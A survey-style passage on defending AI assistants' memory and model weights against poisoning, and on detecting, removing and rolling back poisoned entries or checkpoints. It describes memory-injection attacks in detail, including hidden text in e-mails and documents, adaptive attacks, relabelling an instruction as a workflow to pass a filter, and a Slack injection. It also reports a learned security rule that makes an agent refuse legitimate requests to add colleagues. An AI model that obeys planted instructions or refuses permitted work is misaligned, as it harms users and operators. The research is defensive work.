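The simplest way to defend an assistant's memory is to give the model an instruction. Pulipaka and colleagues tested four defences of this kind on assistants that manage their own memory. The first was a plain instruction not to form memories from requests in outside content. The second was an optimised version of that instruction, which a program repeatedly rewrote to work better against attacks. The third used labelled tags to mark outside content as untrusted, with a strict reminder to save nothing from inside them. The fourth combined the tags with the plain instruction.

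The plain instruction alone was a poor defence for most models. It stopped every attack on Gemini 3.1 Pro, but GPT-5.4 still saved 96.8% of the false preferences, beliefs and personal details, and GPT-5.5 saved 94.6%.

The researchers then repeated their automated search for an effective attack with access to the defended prompt, to simulate an adaptive attacker who knows the defence and designs the attack around it. The table gives injection rates for the same kind of false entry.

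| Model | Optimised instruction: original attack | Optimised instruction: adaptive attack | Tags and instruction: original attack | Tags and instruction: adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 2.6% | 16.0% | 26.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.2% | 15.2% | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 6.2% | 64.6% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
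| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.4% | 25.2% | 68.2% | 56.4% |

For DeepSeek's 25.2%, the paper's text gives 21.8%.

The results for Kimi K2.6 show why the adaptive test matters. The rate was 6.2% with the optimised instruction, which looked fairly safe, but a new search raised it to 64.6%. Tags protected Kimi much better and DeepSeek much worse, so a developer cannot choose a defence based on results from another company's model.

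The low rates in the adaptive columns don't guarantee safety either. In several cases, including against DeepSeek with tags, the adaptive attack did worse than the original, so the search had not found the best possible attack. A real attacker would use whichever of the two worked better. A longer search might also do better against the models that look safe now.

The assistants still saved things when users asked directly, under both the plain and the optimised instructions. A request to remember something from a document, such as the dates in an itinerary, is harder to handle because the assistant has to save outside content.

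### Scanning the document first

A developer can remove the attack before the assistant reads it, rather than rely on the assistant to resist. Pulipaka and colleagues used separate models to look for planted requests in documents and cut them out. The best of these scanners, Gemma-4-26B, scored above 0.96 at locating the planted text.

They also trained simple classifiers, known as probes, on a model's internal activity as it read clean and poisoned documents. With as few as 125 training documents, probes reached an AUROC above 0.95, meaning that a randomly chosen poisoned document scored higher than a randomly chosen clean one more than 95% of the time. A probe moved to a different model performed close to chance unless the researchers first aligned the two models' internal representations.

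A scanner with such scores can still raise many false alarms. Suppose one document in 10,000 is poisoned, and the scanner catches 95% of poisoned documents but also flags 5% of clean ones. It would flag about 500 clean documents for every attack it caught. Users may never notice if the scanner only removes a sentence from each, but they will soon want to turn it off if it blocks the documents.

Scanners also tend to miss false statements that contain no command. *When Agents Remember Too Much* tested two existing detectors on the e-mails from its GhostWriter attack. One, a model trained to find hidden instructions, caught none of them. The other, which asks a general-purpose model to look for such instructions, caught 85% of the e-mails that gave orders but only 6% of those that stated false facts or made polite requests.

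### Deciding what may enter the store

The same study proposes a defence called AM-Sentry, which checks each entry before the agent saves it, whatever the source document looked like. It has three saving policies of increasing strictness. The loosest asks a language model only whether the entry will be useful. In the middle policy, a language model gives the entry four scores between 0 and 1, and ordinary code combines them:

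usefulness = 0.6 · utility + 0.4 · trust

vulnerability = type · (1 − origin)

The agent saves the entry if its usefulness is above 0.4 and its vulnerability is below 0.6. The type score is 1 for an instruction, 0.7 for a workflow, 0.1 for a contact detail and 0 for a fact. The origin score is 1 for the user and 0.2 for an untrusted e-mail.

An instruction from an untrusted e-mail has a vulnerability of 1 · 0.8 = 0.8, so the policy rejects it. The same demand presented as a workflow has a vulnerability of 0.56, which is low enough to pass. A false e-mail address for a colleague gets only 0.08, although redirecting mail to a false address was one of the attacks the researchers wanted to stop. A false fact gets zero, whoever sent it. Any of these last three can enter the store if the model considers it essential, even when the model gives it no trust.

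Predictably, the middle policy let most attacks through. With GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, at least 70% of the false entries got into each of the five memory systems tested.

The strictest policy scores each entry on a seven-point checklist and rejects any entry that could change the agent's behaviour in a harmful way, however well it scores on the other points. A second model then looks for signs that the entry has manipulated the first. This policy let in an average of 15% of false entries with GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Llama 3.1 8B could not apply the checklist properly and let in 77%.

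AM-Sentry can check entries again when the agent retrieves them. This second screen drops entries that are irrelevant to the request, contradict trusted information, or contain instructions or unverifiable claims from an untrusted source. With the strictest policy and the retrieval screen together, the attack changed the agent's behaviour in fewer than 12% of cases on average, or 20% with Llama.

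Screening made the agents only slightly less useful. The researchers gave the agents a simulated working week of e-mails and meetings, then tested their recall and tool use. With the memory system A-MEM, the similarity between the agents' answers and the correct ones typically fell by 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1 when the strictest policy or the retrieval screen was on. Llama was again the exception, because it rejected many legitimate entries even under the loosest policy.

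The simulation covered only five days, which may be too short to show what an assistant loses by rejecting useful entries for a year. The researchers chose the weights in the formulas by intuition and did not test an attacker who knew about the defence. Anyone who knew the middle policy could get around it just by describing an instruction as a workflow.

### Scoring entries by where they came from

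AM-Sentry has a language model judge an entry's origin along with its content. Wu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Forget to Improve*, instead use a record of provenance that the software keeps with each entry. Their system, CURATOR, is for agents on small devices that share what they have learned with one another. It gives each entry m the score

ρ(m) = [V(m) − λ · (η(m) + π(m))] / b(m)

V is the entry's estimated value for future tasks, η is the risk that it is outdated or too specific, and b is its size in bytes. The provenance risk π depends on the entry's source (outside, another agent or the agent's own work), how it has been reinforced over several sessions, and how much it resembles an instruction. The weight λ determines how much these risks count. An agent accepts an entry from another agent only if ρ is above a fixed threshold.

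An attacker can make a poisoned entry look useful, which raises its value V, so a filter based on value alone would keep the entry. In tests with four poisoned entries, the attack succeeded 75% of the time without provenance scoring and never with it. When Wu, Ding and colleagues removed only the term π, the success rate returned to 75%. Provenance scoring also kept the success rate at zero with as many as 15 poisoned entries, and the agents' accuracy on ordinary tasks did not fall.

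The paper calls this zero "structural rather than statistical". In its test, poison could reach the store only by passing the admission check, which scored every poisoned entry below the threshold. The result therefore doesn't cover poison that arrives by another route or carries a false label. When the attacker forged the label so that an entry seemed to come from the agent's own work, the attack's success rate rose to 30% with 15 poisoned entries.

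An attacker may not need to forge the label, because if an agent reads a poisoned web page and saves its own summary, the summary really is the agent's work. The same is true of the records an agent makes after acting on poisoned content. To close this gap, the software would have to pass the page's low trust on to everything the agent derives from it. On a small network of real devices, where agents shared entries by radio, the attack still worked 2% to 3% of the time with provenance scoring, compared with more than 60% without it.

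### Asking the user before saving

An assistant could also require its user to approve each new entry. The request has to come from the software, not from the model's replies, because an attacker can make the model produce a misleading question, as Rehberger did with Gemini. A safer design would show the entry's exact text and source, and save the entry only when the user presses a button that the model cannot operate.

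People would easily spot a false entry about their own diet or preferences, but would find it harder to judge whether a supplier has really changed its address. They may also stop reading approval requests if there are too many, which is likely with an assistant that builds memories from all past chats. When an agent checks e-mail on a schedule, nobody is there to approve new entries, so the software would have to keep them out of use until the owner reviews them. None of the memory experiments above tested approval by real users, so it is unknown how many false entries they would catch.

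### Defences that learn from attacks

Attackers keep changing their methods, so some researchers have built defences that learn from each attack. These defences have their own memory, which attackers can also try to poison.

*MEMBRANE* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard that decides whether to let each request through to a language model. Each entry in the guard's memory pairs a description of when to block a certain kind of harmful request with a description of similar but harmless requests to allow. The guard adds and revises entries as it encounters new attacks.

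To test the guard, Choi and colleagues trained it on clean examples, then added poison amounting to 20% of its memory. The attacker controlled the feedback but could not write to the memory directly. Poison that presented harmful requests as safe raised the share of harmful requests that got through from 2.1% to 2.5%. Poison that presented harmless requests as harmful raised the share of harmless requests refused from 10.8% to 15.4%.

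Most of the poisoned entries never reached the guard's decision. The guard retrieved poisoned entries for at most 7.5% of requests, and a separate relevance check removed a third or more of those. The guard used the remaining entries only as background for its decision, not as instructions. An attacker who could write directly to the memory did more damage, raising wrongful refusals to 32.1%, though harmful requests still got through no more than 2.5% of the time. Giving unchecked entries a tenth of the normal weight in retrieval brought wrongful refusals back down to 10.8%.

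Noor and Jiang (2026), in *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents*, got a far worse result with a different defence, SED. After each task, SED judges whether the agent did something harmful, and if so, it writes a security rule for later tasks. The attack has three steps:

1. The attacker hides an instruction in content that the agent reads on the messaging service Slack. It tells the agent to add an outsider to a private channel, and the agent obeys.
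2. SED correctly recognises this as harmful and writes a rule against it. The rule is too broad, and treats adding people to channels as dangerous in general.
3. When the real user later asks the agent to add or invite a colleague, the agent refuses.

Before the attack, an agent running on a Nemotron model completed all 50 legitimate requests of this kind. After one poisoned episode, it completed 18. Tasks unrelated to membership were unaffected. The original attack failed in all 60 later attempts, so the defence was no weaker against attackers, but it now obstructed the user. Later harmless use raised the success rate to about 60% to 65%, but the rule stayed in memory.

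Both defences kept blocking attacks and mainly became too strict. The two results look more contradictory than they are because the studies measured this strictness differently. Choi and colleagues averaged refusals over a broad set of requests, while Noor and Jiang counted only five tasks that the bad rule was likely to affect. If those five had been among 100 tasks and the other 95 had all succeeded, overall success would have fallen from 100% to only about 97%.

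Another difference is that each pair in Membrane's memory includes something the guard should allow, whereas SED learns only from the harmful episode. When Choi and colleagues removed paired learning from Membrane, wrongful refusals on one benchmark rose from 3.5% to 15.3% without any poisoning. When Noor and Jiang gave SED a matching harmless example, the success rate on legitimate requests rose from 52% to 82% in a second set of runs.

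They also built an automatic check that tests each new rule on made-up legitimate requests and narrows any rule that would block them. The check raised the rate to 88%. On a second model, gpt-oss-120b, the rate was 72% with the harmless example and 60% with the check. Neither method brought the rate back to 100%, partly because the agent sometimes refused a legitimate request even when the rule allowed it.

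A filter for false labels would not have stopped the attack on SED, because the attack was correctly labeled as harmful, but SED learned the wrong rule from it. The attack could work only if the agent first obeyed the hidden instruction. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 never did in Noor and Jiang's tests, so SED had nothing to learn from. Even without an attacker, SED sometimes misclassified legitimate work, such as adding a colleague to a channel, as harmful, which could produce the same kind of rule.

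### What European law will require

The European Union's AI Act will legally require some protection against these problems in high-risk systems, such as software that helps decide who gets a job or a loan. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after release to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the system's later input. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes such a feedback loop as a cycle in which a model's outputs change the data it receives. An agent that stores records of its own poisoned actions is one example.

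That rule does not mention attackers, but another part of the article requires high-risk systems to be able to resist unauthorised third parties who try to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. The law firm Lewis Silkin lists data poisoning and model poisoning among the problems that technical measures should address where appropriate. A stranger who hides text in an e-mail is clearly an unauthorised third party. It is less clear whether the term covers a registered user who gives false ratings, since the company invited that user to give ratings.

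These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them shortly before that date. They now apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027, according to *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* by the law firm White & Case. For high-risk systems embedded in products, they apply from 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, an association of leasing companies.

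## Finding and removing poison from memory and from weights

No screen catches all poison. Cleaning up what gets through requires noticing that something is wrong, tracing it to the memory entries or training examples responsible, removing them, and verifying that the effect is gone.

Suppose an attacker wants a bank's customers to call a false support number that the attacker answers. In one version, hidden text in a shared document makes an assistant save the number in the memory it keeps for one user. In the other, the attacker uses accounts they control to reward answers that contain the number, until the model all users share starts giving it out. This second version assumes an unusually successful attack, since Hilel and colleagues could rarely get a model to state an invented fact in answer to an open question. In both versions, someone notices after a week.

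### Noticing that something is wrong

If an assistant's memory holds a false phone number for a user's bank, she may suspect nothing until she calls it and is asked for her password, since assistants are supposed to remember such details. Microsoft advises people to look through their assistant's saved memories, delete any they don't remember creating, and consider a full reset if they have clicked questionable links. It also suggests asking the assistant to explain a suspicious recommendation and give references. This may reveal the false entry, but the same model writes the explanation with the same poisoned context, so a plausible answer doesn't show that the memory is clean.

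Microsoft also gives security teams searches to run on their company's e-mail, Teams messages and click records. The searches look for links that open an assistant with a pre-filled prompt containing words such as "remember" or "trusted". By default they cover only the past week, so they miss earlier clicks unless an investigator extends the period to 30 days. They would not find the bank attack, because its text was in a document, not a link.

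False alarms, already a problem for document scanners, also limit the detectors that monitor an assistant's sessions. *Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers* (Giovanny, Bayuningtyas and Mukharom, 2026) compared eight families of defences over 3,249 sessions. The classic defences, which look for suspicious patterns in the text, flagged 35% to 50% of harmless sessions.

Integrity checks on stored history did far better. They detected all 126 alterations in the tests of each model and raised no false alarms. The software computes a short fingerprint of the text when storing it, then computes another when loading it and compares the two. This detects tampering with the stored text, but it would miss the false support number, because the assistant saved that number in the normal way and nobody has changed it since.

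The company behind a shared model will probably learn of poisoning from user complaints. A single report of a wrong phone number looks like an ordinary mistake. Several reports of the same wrong number are much stronger evidence of poisoning, but somebody has to compare the reports to notice that they match.

### What users can see and delete

ChatGPT can list sources below an answer, such as the past chat, saved memory, file or e-mail that contributed to it. This may be the quickest way to trace the number, although OpenAI warns that the list may not show every factor. The "Don't mention this again" control makes ChatGPT refer to the information less but leaves the source in place. Saved memories and chats are separate, so deleting one leaves the other.

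What ChatGPT infers from past chats is harder to inspect than a saved memory, because it changes as ChatGPT updates what it treats as useful. If a user turns off the reference to past chats, ChatGPT deletes what it inferred from them, which can take up to 30 days. The chats themselves stay in her history, and if she later turns memory on again, ChatGPT may form new memories from them, which could bring back the false number.

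Claude's memory is easier to read. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, the settings show everything Claude remembers, divided into topics, and users can read, edit or delete each one. Deleting a conversation does not delete the memories that came from it, except in an older version that some Enterprise customers still have. Deleting a memory also doesn't delete the original conversation, which Claude can still search on paid plans, so the user in the example would have to delete both.

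At a company that uses Claude, account owners cannot open an employee's individual memories, and Anthropic does not log employees' edits to them. Exports include memory entries, so a security team could search an export for the false number, but it would not find an entry that an employee had deleted, even if the employee had already called the number.

Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* describes a settings page for information that users ask Gemini to save. Gemini also remembers information from conversations, which Google tells users to remove by deleting every chat that contains it. People with work or school accounts cannot delete chats, according to Google's *Find & manage your recent chats in Gemini Apps*, so they would need help from an administrator.

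### Summaries and copies that survive

*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that poison can reappear after an apparent clean-up because it remains in summaries, search indices or copies. In *AfterDeleteBench*, Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of one leftover summary. They gave an agent a secret code, let the memory system build a summary that repeated it, and then deleted the original record. When asked for the code, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, gave it correctly in about two thirds of cases, but never in matched runs where the agent had not seen the code.

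In a second test, no complete copy of the code survived, so a search of the memory for the full code would have found nothing. Its three parts remained in separate records, along with a rule for joining them, and three models put the code back together in 62% to 99% of cases.

The first result is less surprising than it sounds, because the summary copied the earlier records word for word. A real summary might have left the code out. When Saleh and colleagues deleted every summary based on the deleted record and rebuilt them from the remaining records, the models no longer recovered the code. This worked because the benchmark kept a complete list of each summary's sources, which a real product may not have.

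In *MemCut*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied secrets that a reader can infer from messages other than the ones that state them. They designed 456 secrets and scattered evidence for each through months of simulated conversation. Deleting the messages that stated a secret made the assistants much worse at answering questions about it. But when the researchers gave the same models all the surviving evidence directly, the models still worked out the secret in 85% to 99% of cases. Even after the researchers deleted ten more messages chosen by a language model, the rate was 39% to 76%.

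False entries should usually be easier to remove than secrets, because a person's other messages tend to support a secret, which is true, while nothing else in the user's life supports a false phone number. When Gao and colleagues deleted the known poisoned entry and let the agent search its memory again, more than 90% of the poisoned answers became clean at each of three levels of difficulty.

The advantage shrinks once the agent has used the false entry, because it may have saved records of doing so. After a week, the number could also be in a note about a call, the user's contact list and a message to her husband. Deleting the original entry would leave these copies in place.

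### Removing the poison and keeping the rest

In *MemSecBench*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can clean their own memories. In each of 310 cases, an agent encountered the attacker's text during an ordinary task. If the agent saved the poison, they later asked it to repair its memory without telling it what was wrong. A repair counted as a success only if the poison was gone or harmless and all the legitimate memories the case required remained.

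The researchers ran the cases on 24 combinations of agent, memory system and model. On average, the agents dealt with the poison in 86.3% of poisoned cases, but they did so without losing legitimate memories in only 56.1%. Most failed repairs removed the poison but also lost legitimate memories, and a test that checked only for the poison would have counted them as successes.

The best and worst combinations both used the memory system A-MEM. Repairs succeeded 93.3% of the time with OpenClaw and GPT-5.5, but only 21.2% of the time with Hermes and DeepSeek V4-Pro. Hermes with GPT-5.5 reached only 24.0%, so on A-MEM the agent software mattered more than the model. Small differences between systems are unreliable because each case ran only once per combination and the judge model agreed with human annotators about 91% of the time.

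An outside program might find poison that the agent cannot. After someone observes harmful behaviour, *MemAudit* (2026) ranks the stored entries by how likely they are to have caused it. The ranking combines an entry's effect on the agent's behaviour with how anomalous the entry looks beside the rest of the memory. Removing the suspicious entries substantially reduced the success of MINJA, the attack on shared memory by Dong and colleagues. *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) proposes weak probes that expose poisoned memories so that the agent can selectively forget them.

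Any method that tests entries one at a time can miss poison stored in more than one entry. If two entries contain the false support number, the agent still finds it after the program removes either one, so neither entry appears to matter. The program would have to remove both together to reveal the effect.

This problem does not arise if the software has recorded each entry's provenance. An investigator who identifies the poisoned document can then remove everything that came from it. *memorywire* (Munirathinam, 2026) proposes a common format for agents' memory and reports that its provenance field is the most effective way to recover a poisoned store. Munirathinam designed both the format and the benchmark behind this result, so an independent test would be useful. If the assistant saved the false number in the same entry as the bank's real address, deleting the entry would remove both,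 so someone has to edit it by hand.

Some memory systems make even a known entry hard to delete. Munirathinam notes that Cognee, an open-source system, does not give outside programs a record's identifier when it saves the record, so those programs cannot delete records individually.

### Restoring a snapshot and checking the result

A snapshot is a dated copy of the whole memory. Yang and colleagues compared snapshots from before and after the attacked session to find which entries the attack had created or changed, and an investigator could do the same. Restoring the earlier snapshot would remove the false number and every later copy of it in the memory. It would also remove whatever the assistant had learned since, which for one user is a week of preferences and plans.

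Consumer products offer only parts of this. Some versions of ChatGPT include a version history for saved memories, and Claude has an experimental feature for exporting memory as a backup. Both leave the old chats, files and e-mails in place, and an assistant can form memories from them again. The user should therefore delete the poisoned document, or at least disconnect the app that contains it, before she restores anything. She should also first save a copy of the false entry as possible evidence. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days, but for safety and debugging.

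To check the result, she can search her memories and chats for the number, with and without spaces or a country code. Then she can ask for the bank's number in several new conversations, wording the question differently each time. For comparison, she can also ask in a ChatGPT temporary chat set to use no personal information. If only her ordinary chats produce the false number, something in her account is still supplying it.

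A few correct answers do not prove that the entry is gone. The MemCut results show that an assistant can fail to retrieve information that is still in its memory, and a different question might bring it up. Saleh and colleagues also found that automatic tests could record a failure even though the model had disclosed the secret, because the answer was in the wrong format. She should read the full answers and repeat the check after a few days, because memory updates take time. Any task already running when she deleted the entry may still have the number in its context.

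### Returning to an earlier checkpoint

The company that runs the shared model has no list of facts to search. If someone notices the false answer after a week, about 33 checkpoints have shipped on Cursor's five-hour schedule. If the company has kept them, it can prompt each one for the bank's number. If the false answer persisted once it appeared, the company can instead test the middle checkpoint, discard the half that cannot contain the first bad one, and repeat. Six rounds are enough for up to 64 checkpoints.

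An occasional false answer takes more work to find. Suppose a checkpoint gives the attacker's number in 2% of its answers. A test of 100 independent answers would miss it 13% of the time, because 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13. With 300 answers, the chance of missing it falls to about 0.2%.

The checkpoint just before the first visible error may not be clean, because the attacker's earlier ratings could have changed the model's weights without yet changing its answers. The safe choice is a checkpoint from before the attacker's first rating, if the company can determine when that rating was made. Restoring that checkpoint discards everything the model has learned from users since then, including any improvements in safety. The company must also block the attacker's accounts, or the restored model may learn the false number again.

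Rolling back a model can take as little as a day, as it did with GPT-4o. While the weights are still poisoned, a company can protect users by filtering the false number out of the model's answers.

Comparing fingerprints can prove that the restored weights are identical to the old ones, but only tests of the model's behaviour can help determine whether the old ones were clean. If n independent answers contain no false number, the company can be about 95% confident that the model gives false numbers at a rate below 3/n. With 3,000 answers, this limit is 0.1%, so if 100,000 people then ask for the bank's number, up to about 100 could still receive the false one. The test also covers only the kinds of question that the testers thought to ask.

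### Retraining without the attacker's data

To recover what the model learned from honest users that week, the company can start from the clean checkpoint and train again on the same data without the attacker's examples. This requires the original data and a record of who supplied each example. Privacy rules can make this difficult. Anthropic, for instance, separates rated conversations from user IDs, which protects users but could make it harder to remove one attacker's ratings.

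By then, honest users who received the false number may also have added bad data by giving the answer a thumbs up before calling the number. The company would have to delete the attacker's ratings and search everyone's conversations for the number. The remaining conversations also contain replies from checkpoints that the company has withdrawn, and Cursor's developers prefer, with good reason, data from the current model, so losing a week of learning may be the better choice.

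Retraining can fail to remove poison when the developer has traced only part of it. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (2024), Goel, Prabhu and colleagues tested unlearning methods on image classifiers when only some of the manipulated data had been identified. Most methods, including retraining from scratch without the identified examples, worked only if the developer had found most of the manipulated data. The remaining examples were enough to teach the model the same thing again.

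Developers can make retraining cheaper by planning for it. *Machine Unlearning*, a 2021 paper by Bourtoule and colleagues, proposes dividing the training data into shards, training a separate model on each, and combining the models' predictions. To remove an example, the developer retrains only the model for its shard. If k poisoned examples fall at random into S shards, the expected share of shards that need retraining is

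1 − (1 − 1/S)ᵏ

With 20 shards, 20 poisoned examples affect about 64% of them, and 100 examples affect more than 99%. Keeping all of an account's data in one shard would help against an attacker with few accounts. But the method produces many separate models, so it is poorly suited to a company that updates a single large model several times a day.

### Unlearning

Machine unlearning tries to get the benefit of retraining without the cost. Let D be all the training data, P the poisoned part, and θ_D the weights after training on D. An unlearning method U should give

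U(θ_D, P) ≈ θ_{D∖P}

where D∖P is the data without the poison.

Removing a poisoned value from the running average described earlier is easy. A poisoned value x that arrived k updates before the end contributes exactly η(1 − η)ᵏx to the result, so the developer can replace that contribution with the one an honest value would have made. In a language model, the poison changes the weights that the training program uses to compute every later gradient. Its effect spreads into all later updates, so the developer cannot subtract it as a separate term. Practical methods only approximate removal. Some train the model to do worse on the poisoned examples, and others continue training on clean data, which may make the effect fade.

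*Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024), the best-known test of these methods on poison, applied several of them to image classifiers and language models. The methods failed to remove the effects of several types of attack, even when the developer knew exactly which examples were poisoned and had a fairly large computing budget. They also offered little advantage over retraining.

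One explanation in that paper is that poison moves the weights in directions that clean data hardly affects. This fits the earlier point that training on one subject may barely change a false answer about another. If so, more clean data on general subjects would do little to correct the bank's number. Training on the correct number should help more, though the model could still give the false one when a question is worded differently.

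*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, published in 2025, describes tests of models from which developers had tried to remove particular texts and facts. Methods designed to preserve the model's other abilities left an average of 21% of the unwanted knowledge. When the researchers compressed the weights to four bits each, as companies often do to save money, the figure rose to 83%. The experiments did not involve poison, but they show that a company should test the compressed version it deploys.

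Poison is even harder to find and remove when a system learns in several ways. Saleh and colleagues describe another team's 2026 method that suppresses information in the weights and the stored memory together, since either can supply it after the other has been cleaned. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026) considers coding agents that modify themselves to do better on a benchmark. After a poisoned benchmark had corrupted such an agent, the corruption persisted without the benchmark. The paper does not rule out decontaminating the agent with a different benchmark, but concludes that this looks difficult, particularly for a defender who does not know how the poisoned one worked.

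### Adapters that a company can throw away

An adapter is a small set of extra weights that modifies a model without changing the original ones. In LoRA, a common design, the model uses

W' = W + BA

in place of a weight matrix W. Training changes only B and A. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. With B of size 4,096 × 8 and A of size 8 × 4,096, the adapter adds 65,536, or 1/256 as many.

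A company can give each user or organisation its own adapter and train only that adapter on their feedback. If one organisation's adapter learns the false support number, the company can delete BA and return to the original W without affecting anyone else. The organisation loses what the model had learned from its staff, unless the company kept an earlier copy of the adapter, which takes little storage because adapters are so small.

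Removing only the poison from an adapter is no easier than removing it from a full model, but starting again takes less work. This advantage disappears if the company merges the adapter into the shared weights or trains the shared model on conversations that the adapter influenced. A single attacker inside the organisation also has more influence over an adapter than over a shared model.

The same false number leaves different work in each case:

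| | One user's memory | One organisation's adapter | Shared model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who was exposed | The user and anyone who got the number from her or her agent | Staff who asked about the bank | Anyone who asked about the bank while an affected checkpoint was in use |
| What to search | Memories, summaries, chats, files and connected apps | The organisation's ratings, conversations and adapter copies | A week of ratings and answers from all users, and about 33 checkpoints |
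| Simplest thorough remedy | Reset the memory and delete its poisoned sources | Delete the adapter | Return to a checkpoint from before the attack |
| What is lost | Everything the assistant remembered about her | Everything the model learned from that organisation | A week or more of learning from everyone |
| Evidence that it is gone | No trace in a search, and correct answers in new sessions | Weights identical to the original model, and correct answers | Weights identical to a checkpoint from before the attack, and correct answers |

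### Whether memory is always easier to clean

A single false entry is easier for a user to remove from memory than from weights. She can find the entry in a list and delete it in minutes, whereas no known method reliably removes a single falsehood from a large model's weights while leaving everything else intact.

Poison can be harder to remove from memory than from weights when the attack reaches many users. Suppose a button on a popular website plants the false number in 10,000 people's assistants. Each person has a separate memory store, and most will never check it. The provider could search all the stores for the number, but that means looking through private memories, and the wording may differ between accounts. If the number were in a shared model, the provider could deploy an old checkpoint and correct the answers for everyone at once.

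An agent's memory can also be hard to clean if the agent has acted on the poison for months and kept no record of where its memories came from. Its owner may then have to choose between a full reset and a search that could miss copies, and the reset may lose more than rolling back a model's weights would. So memory is not always easier to clean than weights. Removing one thing and keeping the rest is easier in memory, but restoring everything at once can be easier with weights if the company has kept a clean checkpoint.

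### Harm outside the system

Deletion and rollback don't undo what people and agents have already done. If the user gave her password to the attacker, she has to change it and warn her bank. Messages her agent sent still contain the false number, and their recipients may save it in their own assistants' memories. In the shared-model case, if the company still has its logs, it should search them for answers containing the number and warn everyone who received one. Insecure code that programmers accepted from a coding model stays in their projects even after the company withdraws the checkpoint that wrote it.
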